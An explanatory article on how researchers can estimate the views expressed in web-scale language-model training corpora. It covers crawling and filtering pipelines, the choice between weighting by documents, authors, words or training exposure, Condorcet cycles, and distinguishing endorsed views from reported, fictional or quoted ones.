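# Estimating the human preferences present in web-scale training corpora

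## How web text becomes training data, and why its preferences are hard to read

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. Its developers collect a very large body of writing, called the training corpus, and adjust the program's internal numbers until it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) as well as they can get it to. Most of that writing comes from the public web, where people wrote news reports, product reviews, recipes, sermons and forum arguments for other people to read. The writers praised some things and condemned others, and a model that learns to predict their words also learns patterns in what they praised and condemned.

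Estimating the human preferences in a corpus means working out from the text what its writers favoured and how common each view was. Such an estimate is mainly useful for comparing a model's values with those in the text it learned from. Developers and critics argue about whether a model has kept those values or departed from them, and nobody can settle that without knowing what the text expresses. A corpus of several trillion tokens is too long for anyone to read, so the estimate has to come from sampling, counting and inference.

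### One page's route into a model

Suppose that in 2019 a resident of a small English-speaking town publishes a blog post arguing that the council should close the high street to cars. A model can usually learn from the post only if a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, has found it. The most important crawler here belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 after leaving Google. According to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), its aim was to give researchers and small firms the kind of web data that only large search companies had. Common Crawl curates very little, and it leaves in hate speech, for instance, because somebody may want to study it.

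Common Crawl says its archive holds more than 300 billion pages, and it adds more about once a month. The October 2026 crawl took two weeks and captured 2.16 billion pages from 34.3 million registered domains, including 830.1 million pages at new addresses, according to *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Monthly crawls since August 2025 have ranged from 1.97 to 2.61 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's announcements, although it still advertises three to five billion new pages a month on its home page.

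Links largely decide whether the resident's post is among them. Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality, which adds up 1/*d* over all other domains, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path from that domain to the one being scored. A site that links directly to the blog adds 1 to its score, a site two links away adds ½, and a site with no path to it adds nothing. High-scoring domains get more of their pages into each crawl. The crawler also obeys sites that ask it to stay away, and Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) notes that pages behind paywalls and logins are probably underrepresented. These limits are still changing. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a trade body of US publishers demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected articles and delete those it holds.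 Pages the crawler misses are also missing from everything built on the archive, and *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) points out that no later filter can recover them.

Developers do not train on the archive as it stands. They cut it down first, and few of them publish the details. One who does is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the counts for the web part of the corpus behind Ai2's Olmo 3 models:

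| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters, English only | 38.8 billion |
| Exact copies removed | 12.8 billion |
| Near-copies removed | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages cut | 9.7 billion |
| Sampled into the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Software first strips out the page's code and keeps the words. Rules then drop pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that are too short or too long, and documents full of symbols or internal repetition. A small classifier predicts each document's language, and the pipeline discards whatever does not look like English, though other corpora keep other languages.

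Suppose the local newspaper and a cycling group both reprinted the post. Deduplication reduces identical copies to one. It also groups copies that differ only in small details, such as a header or footer, and keeps the most recently crawled copy from each group. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that this discards information, since the number of copies is a weak sign of quality. It also discards some evidence of how many people thought the text worth repeating, which matters for estimating preferences.

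Next, a quality filter scores the remaining text. Ai2 trained its classifier with question-and-answer text and chat conversations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones, so "quality" in this pipeline means resemblance to the good examples. For Dolma, the corpus it released in 2023, Ai2 used simple rules instead, reasoning that model-based filters often have biases that are hard to detect.

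The developers then decide how much of each kind of text to use. Ai2 sorted its web pages into 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology, and 20 quality tiers. The team trained many very small models on different mixtures and measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to a set of test tasks. They then used a regression on those results to find the mixture with the best predicted average. This sharply raised the share of science and software pages, leaving less room for other topics. Although the procedure doesn't measure opinions, it changes which opinions a model is trained on. In the final mix, web pages supply 76 percent of the tokens, academic PDFs 14 percent and computer code 7 percent, with mathematics, research papers and Wikipedia making up the rest. The 2023 Dolma also contained books from Project Gutenberg.

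Some pages appear in the training data more than once. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-scoring 40 percent of documents on a topic are removed and the top 5 percent appear seven times. A model might then be trained seven times on the resident's post and never on her neighbour's clumsily written rebuttal. Exposure is how often a text or a view appears in training, repeats included, and it can differ a good deal from the text's share of the corpus, as it did for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Common Crawl supplied more than 80 percent of GPT-3's tokens by Baack's account, but 60 percent of the training mix according to *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, as reported by Tobitt. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI drew on Common Crawl less heavily, relative to its size, than on its smaller sources.

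All of this happens during pretraining, the first and longest stage, which used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. A shorter stage, often called midtraining, follows. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, shrinks. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about 57 percent of them from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, which mostly means that another model wrote or rewrote the text. One of these sources consists of multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made from Reddit discussions, so it still contains people's words, but indirectly.

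The result is a base model, which continues any text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reward it for good answers of its own. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the data subjects, whose internet writing fills the pretraining corpus, often without their knowledge, from the annotators, whose rankings of model outputs supply the "human preferences" of post-training. If an assistant favours car-free streets, that preference may come from the data subjects, the annotators, or the developers who instructed the annotators.

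### Corpora that outsiders can search

Open corpora, which outsiders can download and search, are much rarer than open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, list 23 families of models, 21 of which have open weights, but researchers can't learn directly from the weights what text a model was trained on. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on Ai2's first model of that name, says that even developers who release a model often withhold its pretraining data.

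Five open corpora come up repeatedly. The pairings of corpus and model below draw on Ai2 and *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), and the description of FineWeb draws on *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

| Corpus | Builder | Contents | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google | One Common Crawl release, from April 2019, after filtering | T5 |
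| The Pile | EleutherAI | Filtered Common Crawl with many smaller collections, such as technical and biomedical documents | GPT-Neo, Pythia |
| RefinedWeb | Technology Innovation Institute | Filtered Common Crawl | Falcon |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | More than 18.5 trillion tokens of English web text from Common Crawl | Meant as a baseline for pretraining research |
| Dolma | Ai2 | 3 trillion tokens in 2023: web pages, code, papers, books, Wikipedia | OLMo; a successor, Dolma 3, trained Olmo 3 |

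All five corpora draw on Common Crawl, as does much of the commercial work. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used some filtered version of it. A finding about Dolma therefore has some bearing on models that weren't trained on Dolma, though how much depends on how similar their filters and mixtures were to Dolma's.

The term "open" is also imprecise. argmin's *Open and Shut* calls a model open if any team with the corpus, the software and enough computing power could build it from scratch. But it notes that models with closed training text generated parts of the later training data for Olmo, its own example of an open model.

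Two search tools recur in work on open corpora. What's In My Big Data counts and searches for phrases, web domains and duplicates across a whole corpus. Infini-gram is narrower but very fast, and returns the number of times an exact string of words occurs. Its index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows, so all occurrences of a phrase sit together and can be counted by finding the first and last. Such counts measure only how often a particular wording appears. A search for "close the high street" finds the resident's post, a news item quoting it and the neighbour's rebuttal, but misses the man who wrote that the cars had to go.

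### Preference, value, opinion, stance

Researchers often use "preferences" loosely for several things, and the differences between them matter when counting. A preference in the strict sense ranks one option above another, as when the resident would rather have a street without cars than one with more parking. A value is a general priority behind many such choices, in her case perhaps children's safety. Equality and security are other values. An opinion is a judgment a person holds, whether or not they write it down. The resident may well think, for example, that the shopkeepers exaggerate the trade they would lose.

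A stance is support for, opposition to or neutrality about a stated position. Her post's stance toward the position "the council should close the high street to cars" is support. Stance is the easiest of these to measure because the text and the position are both on the page. Inferring opinions or values from stances also requires assumptions about the writer.

### What stands in the way

Four obstacles make that inference hard. The simplest is that a view's share of the text can differ from its share of the population. Say the town has 10,000 residents, of whom 4,000 want the street closed. Twenty supporters write ten posts each, and fifty opponents write one each. Supporters then account for 80 percent of the posts, but only 29 percent of the writers and 40 percent of the residents. Training on the better-written posts more than once would shift the proportions again. Some pages also have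 no human writer. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in a share of the recent pages it sampled from Common Crawl.

Counting each writer once does not fix the estimate either, because the writers are not a representative sample of any particular population. In the town, 40 percent support the closure, but the 70 people who wrote about it chose to do so, and the crawler and filters then kept only some of their posts. Selection means all the steps that determine whose text enters a corpus. Common Crawl's staff told Baack that their archive is far from the entire web, and the web itself represents the population poorly.

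Stating a view is also different from endorsing it. The resident's post supports the closure but may quote the shopkeepers' association at length to answer it, and a program that looks only for hostile sentences about the closure would then find many. Novels, court reports and encyclopedia articles often contain views their authors do not hold.

A more basic difficulty is that developers do not disclose the corpus for most commercial models. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026. Knowing the name of a source helps little. Microsoft used Common Crawl for its MAI models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed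 web data*, but outsiders still do not know which pages survived the filters or how many times each was used in training.

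## What "the preferences in a corpus" can mean

Someone who says that a corpus favours car-free streets may mean that most of its documents do, or most of its writers, or most of the words a model trained on. One of these claims can be true of a corpus while the others are false. The article *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that every quantitative study should be able to name its estimand, the quantity it aims to estimate, and should define it in terms that exist outside any statistical model. At least five quantities could be the estimand in a study of the preferences in a corpus.

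### Five shares and ten documents

Suppose ten documents in a corpus take a side on whether the council should close the high street to cars. Author A wrote eight of them, each a 500-word post in favour. Author B wrote one 6,000-word essay against the closure, and Author C wrote one 1,000-word column against it.

Let *m* be the number of documents that take a side on the closure. For each such document *i*, let *sᵢ* be 1 if it supports the closure and 0 if it opposes it. Let *nᵢ* be its length in words, *kᵢ* the number of the *m* documents that its author wrote, and *rᵢ* the number of times the model trains on it. For a population of *P* people, let *yⱼ* be 1 if person *j* supports the closure and 0 otherwise.

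| Target quantity | Formula | Support in the toy corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents | Σ *sᵢ* / *m* | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| Share of words | Σ *nᵢsᵢ* / Σ *nᵢ* | 4,000 / 11,000 = 36% |
| Share of authors | Σ (*sᵢ*/*kᵢ*) / Σ (1/*kᵢ*) | 1 / 3 = 33% |
| Share of training exposure | Σ *rᵢnᵢsᵢ* / Σ *rᵢnᵢ* | 4,000 / 23,000 = 17%, if training passes over B's essay three times and everything else once |
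| Share of a human population | Σ *yⱼ* / *P* | Unknown |

All of these except the population share are averages of the same ten stances with different weights. Counting documents gives A eight votes because A posts often. Counting authors gives each author one vote, which is split if the author changed sides. Counting words gives B more than half the total weight.

The exposure share weights documents by length because a model learns from every token, so one pass over B's essay counts about twelve times as much as one pass over one of A's posts. Repeated passes multiply that weight. With seven passes, the number in Ai2's Olmo 3 example, B's essay would lower support to 9 percent. A document that the filters remove has an *rᵢ* of zero, so it doesn't count.

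The word and exposure shares are based on the assumption that every word of a document carries its stance. If B spent 5,500 words on the history of the market square and 500 on the closure, counting only the relevant words would raise support from 36 percent to 73. Neither figure is wrong, but an analyst has to say whether they are measuring text by opponents or text expressing opposition.

Unlike the other figures, the population share cannot be calculated from the ten documents, because the residents who wrote nothing could be on either side.

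Published estimates mostly count documents. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from open corpora and counted how many supported or opposed each of eight policies, so a short comment counts as much as a long report. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, also used the document as the unit, for 32 US Supreme Court cases. But they fetched only documents under 4,000 words, because of limits in their search tool and in the model that scored the stances. Applying the same rule to the toy corpus would remove B's essay and raise support to 89 percent of documents, 50 percent of authors and 80 percent of words.

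The loss can be large. For a case on handgun bans, Xu and colleagues' search terms matched 5,903 documents in Dolma, averaging 32,346 words each. They fetched 1,570 documents averaging 2,380 words, which is about a quarter of the matching documents but only 2 percent of their words. Very long documents are more likely to contain the search terms by chance, so much of the missing text may have nothing to do with handguns. Still, the result describes short documents and does not measure a share of words or of exposure.

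Xu and colleagues' method also averages the strength of stances. A language model rated each document from 1, strongly against the court's decision, to 5, strongly in favour, and they converted the mean rating into a probability of support. A mean of 4 can come from documents that are all mildly favourable, or from a set in which three quarters are strongly in favour and one quarter strongly against. The mean rating therefore doesn't determine the share of supporters, even when both are expressed as numbers between 0 and 1.

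### Direction and salience

All of these shares leave out text that takes no side. They describe direction, which is whether text leans for or against a position given that the position comes up. How often it comes up is its salience. If a corpus of *N* documents has *S* that support a position, *O* that oppose it and *U* that discuss it without taking a side, then, counting by document:

direction = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

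salience = (*S* + *O* + *U*) / *N*

Direction equals twice the share of support, minus one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The toy corpus has a direction of +0.60 by document and −0.27 by word, so which side is ahead depends on the choice of target.

Ceron and colleagues use this formula for direction, and their counts for the Pile show why the number of documents that take a side should be reported with it. In a sample of about 175,000 documents, they found 1,061 in favour of expanded environmental protection and 313 against. On what they call a liberal society, meaning civil rights, minority protections and gender equality, they found 2,697 in favour and 887 against. The directions are almost the same, 0.54 and 0.51, but 2.6 times as many documents take a side on the liberal society, so training on the Pile would expose a model to that argument far more often.

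A widely used method in political science merges the two quantities, which causes problems. To place a party on a left-right scale, it codes each sentence of the party's manifesto as left, right or neither, subtracts the number of left sentences from the number of right ones, and divides by the total number of sentences. *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manifesto with 200 sentences, 100 of them right-wing and none left-wing, which scores 50. Adding 50 sentences that are neither lowers the score to 40, as if the party had moved towards the centre, although it has retracted nothing. A corpus estimate that divided by all documents would make the same mistake on a much larger scale. If the ten documents on the high street were in a corpus of 1,000, the score would be 0.006, which looks like perfect balance.

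Lowe and colleagues therefore score position and importance separately. With *R* right-wing and *L* left-wing sentences, position is log[(*R* + ½)/(*L* + ½)] and importance is log[(*R* + *L* + 1)/*N*], where *N* is now the number of sentences in the manifesto. Their position score keeps rising as one-sided sentences accumulate. It is about 2.4 for five right-wing sentences and no left-wing ones, and 6.9 for five hundred, while the simple ratio is 1 in both cases. This suits a single party, which may repeat itself to show how far it would go, better than it suits a corpus. Five hundred unanimous documents by different people are stronger evidence of agreement than five, but the view they agree on is no more extreme. A share with a margin of error seems a more natural summary of a corpus.

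Emphasis can arguably be treated as the position itself. Saliency theory in political science holds that parties seldom argue for opposite sides of an issue and differ mainly in how much they talk about it. No party campaigns for corruption, for example. Much of a web corpus may follow the same pattern, with direction staying near one end and only salience varying from topic to topic. Lowe and colleagues counter that many issues that look one-sided are not. They cite the 1988 manifesto of the Danish Liberal Party, which insisted that environmental policy must not leave Danish companies worse off than their foreign competitors. The 313 documents in the Pile sample that oppose environmental protection support their point. Reporting both direction and salience covers both kinds of issue.

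A neutral document raises a question and takes no side, or gives both sides equal weight, whereas a silent document never raises it. The writer of a silent document may have had no view, thought the answer too obvious to state, kept quiet out of caution, or been writing about something else. For example, few people post arguments for keeping their town's drinking water clean, but it would be wrong to record the town as indifferent.

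Balance is different from silence. In the Pile sample, 459 documents favour restrictive migration policy and 533 oppose it, which gives a direction of −0.07. This value is near zero because almost a thousand documents take a side and their writers disagree. A near-zero value produced by averaging in documents that take no side would not show such disagreement.

Labels often don't distinguish a document that never mentions an issue from one that discusses it without taking a side. Ceron and colleagues prompted their classifier to report whether a document discusses an issue and, separately, what stance it takes. The stance is "neutral" in both cases, so only the first answer distinguishes them. To test the classifier, annotators labelled 200 Dolma documents by hand and marked between 132 and 174 of them neutral on any given issue, but that label doesn't separate the two cases either.

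Any estimate that includes those who expressed no preference requires an assumption about them. Survey researchers face this problem on a smaller scale. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, a study of elections around the world, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) handled missing ratings in two ways. When a respondent had not rated a party, they placed it last in that person's ranking, then repeated the analysis giving it the median rating of the other respondents. Their main conclusion held, though they note that a different party could come out as the winner. Missing ratings were a minority in their data, but only about 2 percent of documents in the Pile sample took a side on the liberal society, so an assumption about the rest would determine nearly the whole result.

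### The objection that only people have preferences

A critic may say that all this care is wasted, because a corpus has no preferences to estimate. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. To prefer one thing to another is to be disposed to choose it, so only something that can choose has preferences.
2. A corpus cannot choose. It is a collection of text by people who never met to agree on anything.
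3. "The corpus's preferences" could then only mean a collective ranking, made by pooling the rankings of its writers.
4. Pooling does not reliably produce a ranking.
5. The phrase therefore refers to nothing, and an estimate of it estimates nothing.

Legal theorists have argued along similar lines that a legislature has no intention of its own. The claim about pooling is the technical part, and it goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that majorities can run in a circle. The three authors of the toy corpus can show it too, if the council has a further option of charging drivers to enter the street:

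| Author | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Close | Charge | Leave open |
| B | Charge | Leave open | Close |
| C | Leave open | Close | Charge |

B and C still prefer an open street to a closed one, so nobody's stance on the closure has changed. A and C prefer closing the street to charging, and A and B prefer charging to leaving it open. Each comparison has a two-thirds majority and each author is consistent, but the group has no first choice because every option loses to another.

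In post-training, a reward model gives each possible answer a single score for how much people like it. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, assuming no exact ties, such scores can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. In the town, closing would have to score higher than charging, charging higher than leaving open, and leaving open higher than closing, which is impossible.

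The cycle also depends on the target quantity. It appears when each author has one vote. Suppose instead that every document carries its writer's full ranking and counts as one vote. A then has 80 percent of the votes, so the pooled ranking is A's, with closure first. If votes are weighted by word count, B has 55 percent and the pooled ranking is B's, with closure last. The text cannot be used to determine which weighting is right.

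Estimates of how often cycles occur depend heavily on what one assumes. With three options, Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6 percent of the possible ways of dividing people among the six rankings produce a cycle. When people draw their rankings at random, under fairly general conditions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows. Real voters do not rank at random. Barbaro and Kurella reconstructed voters' rankings from surveys on 253 elections in 59 countries and found cycles in five of about 8,100 sets of three parties or candidates. Only one election, Peru's 2011 presidential election, had no overall winner because of a cycle, and that cycle vanished when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. They explain the rarity of cycles by arguing that ideology orders most people's preferences, so that few rank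 the party in the middle last.

Cycles are therefore probably rare when the answers to a corpus question line up along a familiar political divide. The elections are weaker evidence about questions with hundreds of possible answers and no common dimension, such as what makes a good life, and the mathematical result is more relevant there.

The objection applies even without cycles, because the group's favourite can still depend on the voting rule. Barbaro and Kurella give an example in which 60 percent of voters rank A above B above C and 40 percent rank B above C above A. A wins under majority voting. The Borda count here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so B wins by 140 points to 120 for every hundred voters. In the elections they studied, the two rules produced the same winner in 93 percent of cases.

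The objection is correct that a corpus has no single ranking of its own, so a sentence such as "the corpus prefers closure to charging" is at best shorthand. But the conclusion goes too far, because the shares defined above are not collective rankings. Two thirds of the authors prefer closing to charging, and that remains true even when the majority preferences form a cycle. Similarly, a librarian can count twice as many books against a war as for it without concluding that the library opposes the war.

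Researchers already work this way. Liu and colleagues point out that a method that records the share of people who prefer one option to the other, for every pair of options, can represent any set of preferences, including cycles. Xu and colleagues define the leanings of a survey group, a court, a model and a corpus in the same way, as a probability distribution over the answers to a question. The probability of an answer is the share of people in a survey group, the share of judges on a court, or the share of thirty sampled answers from a model. For a corpus, it is calculated from the average rating of the documents. These definitions don't imply that a corpus wants anything. The common notation makes it easy to forget that the units differ, which is another reason to write out the formula.

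Without a single ranking, a developer who wanted to train a model to do "what the corpus prefers" would have to choose a rule for combining the shares, and could not derive that rule from the corpus. Describing what a corpus contains does not require such a rule.

### Matching the quantity to the question

Someone who wants to know what humans prefer needs the population share and has to specify the population. In the survey that Xu and colleagues used, 53.6 percent of respondents agreed that US states may not ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The figure was 77.4 percent among Republicans and 29 percent among Democrats, so a corpus that matched one of these three figures would not match the others. Where a good survey exists, it is more direct evidence than text. Where nobody has run one, text can help, but only after correcting for who writes.

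The author share is the natural target for measuring what the writers expressed, since it keeps one prolific poster from counting as many people. But it is hard to compute because many pages are unsigned or written for an institution. Ceron and colleagues also note that the Pile does not keep the web addresses of its documents, so an analyst cannot group them by site. Analysts usually use the share of documents instead. This is the probability that a document drawn at random from those taking a side is supportive, and it should not be treated as a share of people.

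Exposure, together with salience, is the relevant measure of what a model could have inherited, because a lopsided direction based on a handful of documents may leave little trace in trillions of tokens. Showing that the model learned a preference, and that post-training left it in place, requires evidence from the model itself. Outsiders can calculate exposure only when a developer publishes the final mixture and the number of repeats, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. For an open corpus without those counts, the best available figure is the share of words, which equals exposure only if training used every document the same number of times.

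## Endorsed, reported, mentioned and fictional views

Every share in the previous section depends on labelling documents as for or against a position. This is difficult because people repeat views they don't hold. A news item, a rebuttal or a short story can contain the same words as the resident's post, but only her post is evidence that its writer wants the street closed.

Stance detection, the field that builds programs to assign such labels, has the right aim. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) defines the task as determining an author's position toward a specified target, and notes that position and tone can differ. Its example, "The policy is harsh but necessary", sounds negative but supports the policy. An author's position can also differ from the literal meaning of the words.

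### Seven ways a view can appear

| Appearance | What the writer does | Example | Evidence that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | Puts the view forward as their own | "The council should close the street." | The writer holds the view |
| Reported | Attributes the view to someone else and takes no side | "The cycling group wants the street closed." | Someone holds it, or has at least stated it |
| Rebutted | Repeats the view in order to argue against it | "They want the street closed, which would ruin us." | The writer rejects it and thinks others hold it |
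| Mentioned | Refers to the words themselves | "'Close the high street' fits on a badge." | The wording is in circulation |
| Fictional | Gives the view to an invented speaker | "'Close it tomorrow,' the young mayor told the crowd." | A person can imagine someone holding it |
| Ironic | States the view and expects readers to see that they mean something else, usually the opposite | "Yes, close the street, and then the shops, to save time." | The writer rejects it |
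| Paid or ordered | Puts the view forward for a reason that would apply whatever they believed | A press officer's article in favour of the closure | The employer wants people to believe it |

A useful test of whether a writer endorses a view is whether readers could fairly hold the writer responsible if it proved wrong. If the closure wrecked the town's trade, readers could fairly say that the resident had been wrong, but not that the reporter who covered her campaign had been. Paid speech is so hard to detect because it appears to pass this test, and the press officer's article may use the same sentences as the resident's post.

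Most of these appearances also show that people are discussing the closure, since they seldom rebut or mock a proposal that nobody has raised. Fiction is weaker evidence of this, because a novelist can invent both a proposal and the dispute over it.

### Hard cases

Suppose a novelist writes a Victorian mill owner who defends child labour with wit and real affection for his workers, and readers end up liking him. His speeches are evidence that the novelist can imagine a decent man holding this view, and perhaps that she has read people who did, but not that she holds it herself. The readers' sympathy doesn't change this, because making a bad argument attractive is part of a novelist's job. Anyone with the whole book can see that the mill owner is a character, but a web page may contain only a single chapter with no title. If the narrator of that chapter defends child labour in the first person,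 the text looks just like a blog post by someone who holds that view.

In court judgments, the label depends on how much text the analyst reads at once. A judge may spend six pages setting out the shopkeepers' case against the closure and half a page rejecting it. The whole judgment rebuts their case, but if an analyst cuts it into passages, most of them are neutral reports, and some look like endorsements because the judge has stopped writing "the shopkeepers submit that" before every sentence. A judgment can also report someone who is speaking for someone else. The shopkeepers' barrister was paid to argue their case, so the argument the judge reports is better evidence of what the shopkeepers wanted than of what the barrister thought.

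When a historian of slavery quotes a planter's defence of it from the 1850s, the quotation is strong evidence that someone held the view then, but no evidence that anyone holds it now. She may never write that slavery was wrong, because she expects every reader to know it. Her quotation is a report by the definition above, although few people would doubt that she rejects the view. Keeping that label is safer than guessing her opinion, because the same kind of guess on a contested topic would put the analyst's assumptions into the estimate.

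A product review that calls a blender "quiet, and worth every penny" endorses the blender and suggests that the reviewer values quiet. But if the manufacturer gave the reviewer the blender in return for praise, the review is paid speech, and only a disclosure or the review site's records would reveal that.

Scare quotes let a writer use a word while rejecting it. A neighbour who complains that the council's "consultation" lasted four days is referring to an event while denying that it deserves the name. *How quotation marks do mockery in online politicized discourse* (2024) examined comments across languages and platforms, and found that commenters systematically use quotation marks to express scepticism and derision. In a news item, the same marks usually show that the reporter is not taking a side.

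### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. *The Creation of a Corpus of English Metalanguage* (Wilson, 2012) defines mention precisely enough for annotation. A word or phrase is mentioned if the writer includes it to draw attention to a property of the words, such as their spelling, meaning or original source.

Because annotators struggled to apply the definition directly, Wilson added a substitution test. The annotator replaces the phrase with "that word" or "that name" and checks whether the sentence still means the same thing. "Pedestrianisation has seventeen letters" passes, because "that word has seventeen letters" is equivalent. "Pedestrianisation has ruined trade" fails, because the claim is about the practice rather than the word. The definition counts a phrase's original source as one of its properties, so quoting someone is also mention. Researchers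 who write about "mention" often include the reports and rebuttals that the table above lists separately.

Typography is a poor guide to whether a writer is using words or mentioning them. Wilson searched 5,000 Wikipedia articles for phrases in quotation marks, italics or bold that closely followed a word associated with mention, such as "term" or "call". Only 629 of the 2,393 phrases found (26 percent) were mentions. The rest included titles of publications and words italicized for emphasis. In informal writing, by contrast, people often quote others without marking it.

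### A count that reverses

Suppose an analyst finds 100 passages that state a view V. The writers endorse V in 45 of them, report it in 25, and quote it to rebut it in 20. The other 10 are fiction. Another 60 passages oppose V outright. Direction, as before, is the difference between the number of passages on each side, divided by their sum.

| Counting rule | For V | Against V | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
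| Every passage that states V counts for it | 100 | 60 | +0.25 |
| Rebuttals count against V | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Reports and fiction are also left out | 45 | 80 | −0.28 |

The raw count shows a clear majority for V, but the count of endorsements shows a larger majority against it. The lead shifts by 75 passages in all. The 20 rebuttals account for 40 of these, because reclassifying a rebuttal takes one passage from one side and adds one to the other. Misreading an ironic passage also changes the lead by two, while leaving out a report or a piece of fiction changes it by only one.

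The 35 excluded passages still count toward salience because people are writing about V in them. The analyst also has to sort the passages for and against V by the same rules. All 60 opposing passages in this example are sincere, but in a real corpus some would be reports or fiction, and removing these only from the passages stating V would make V look less popular than it is.

Real proportions can be more lopsided than these. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label three million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They separated pages that promote a harm from pages that only discuss it, such as news reports and criticism. Of the Common Crawl pages, 0.2 percent promoted hate and violence and 1.2 percent discussed them. In FineWeb, a filtered corpus, the figures were 0.3 and 3.5 percent, so discussion outnumbered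 promotion by about twelve to one. Counting every FineWeb page about hate and violence as an endorsement would therefore greatly overstate support for them.

The "discuss" category in these figures combines neutral reports with rebuttals, so it doesn't show how many writers opposed what they described. The labels also contain errors. On pages that experts had labelled by hand, 73 percent of those GPT-4o marked as promoting hate or violence actually did so, and it found 61 percent of all the pages that did. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak result to pages that only report one party's hateful statements about another.

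### Tracking who is committed to what

Linguists worked on this problem well before large language models existed. In FactBank, a collection of text that Saurí and Pustejovsky released in 2009, annotators marked how far the author, and each source the author cites, presents each event as fact. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) illustrates the scheme with a sentence in which a company says it is phasing out old routers. The author presents it as fact that the company said this. The phasing out itself is "unknown" from the author's point of view and true from the company's.

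CommitmentBank (2019) records only the author's commitment, but in sentences whose grammar makes that commitment hard to judge. "He doesn't know that the street is closed" commits the writer to the street being closed, while "He doesn't think that the street is closed" does not. A program that searched only for the words "the street is closed" would treat the two sentences alike.

A related task, quotation attribution, identifies who is speaking in each quotation. The program has to find where the quoted or paraphrased words begin and end, find the verb that introduces them, such as "said" or "claimed", and link that verb to a speaker, who may appear only as "she" or "the group". Together, attribution and commitment annotation identify whose view a passage presents and whether the author shares it, which is much of what the count above requires.

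Language models have been much better at identifying an author's own beliefs than beliefs the author attributes to others. Murzaku and Rambow tested seven models on FactBank and scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. The best score was 78.9 percent for the author's beliefs and 25.3 percent for attributed beliefs. The second score is low partly because the model had to get the source, the event and the label all exactly right. But the best model on attributed beliefs most commonly erred by naming the wrong source, often crediting the author with somebody else's belief. In a corpus estimate, that error would count reported views as endorsed ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

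Even perfect commitment labels can miss a writer's preferences. FactBank records whether a writer presents an event as real, whereas preferences concern what ought to happen. For example, someone who writes "Imagine the high street without cars" commits to no fact but probably wants the cars gone.

### How often models confuse use with mention

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, the best-known experiment on this confusion, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested models from 2023 on 1,826 pairs of texts they had assembled. One text in each pair made a hateful or false claim, and the other was a reply challenging it, which researchers call counterspeech. The replies often repeated the claim's wording, sharing an average of 3.4 consecutive words with it. The models first decided whether each text used the harmful language or mentioned it. In a separate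 task, they decided whether the text was itself hate speech or misinformation.

| Error | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Took a reply to hate speech for a use | 7% | 20% |
| Took a reply to misinformation for a use | 8% | 23% |
| Took a hateful claim for a mention | 20% | 4% |
| Took a false claim for a mention | 50% | 4% |
| Labelled a reply to hate speech hateful | 11% | 9% |
| Labelled a reply to misinformation as misinformation | 22% | 10% |

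The hate speech figures are less certain, with margins of error of four to nine percentage points. GPT-4 made fewer errors overall, but on the use-mention task it mostly erred by treating rebuttals as uses, which would exaggerate support for any view that people often rebut. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to make the opposite error, which would hide some of the support for such views. Changing the model could therefore change which view a corpus appears to favor, even if the text stayed the same.

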